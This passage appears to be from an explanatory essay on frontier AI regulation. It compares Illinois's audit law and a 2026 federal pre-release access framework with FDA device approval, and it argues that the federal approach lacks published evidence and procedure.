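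California's approach follows the spirit of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended "trust but verify". Illinois requires more verification. Its SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditing a company is more like the FDA's inspection of an AED factory than a test of the AED. An audit can reveal that staff ignored their own procedures, as an outside panel did at Guidant, but good procedures don't prove that a model is safe.

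#### Federal access before release

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework to give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of one of its models at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these actions amount to licensing in practice.

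If so, it is approval without most of the procedure. An applicant to the FDA knows what kinds of evidence the agency expects, and the FDA publishes a summary of the evidence behind an approval, so outsiders can criticise the decision, as they did with AEDs. The Information reported that, as of early November 2026, the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing AI models.
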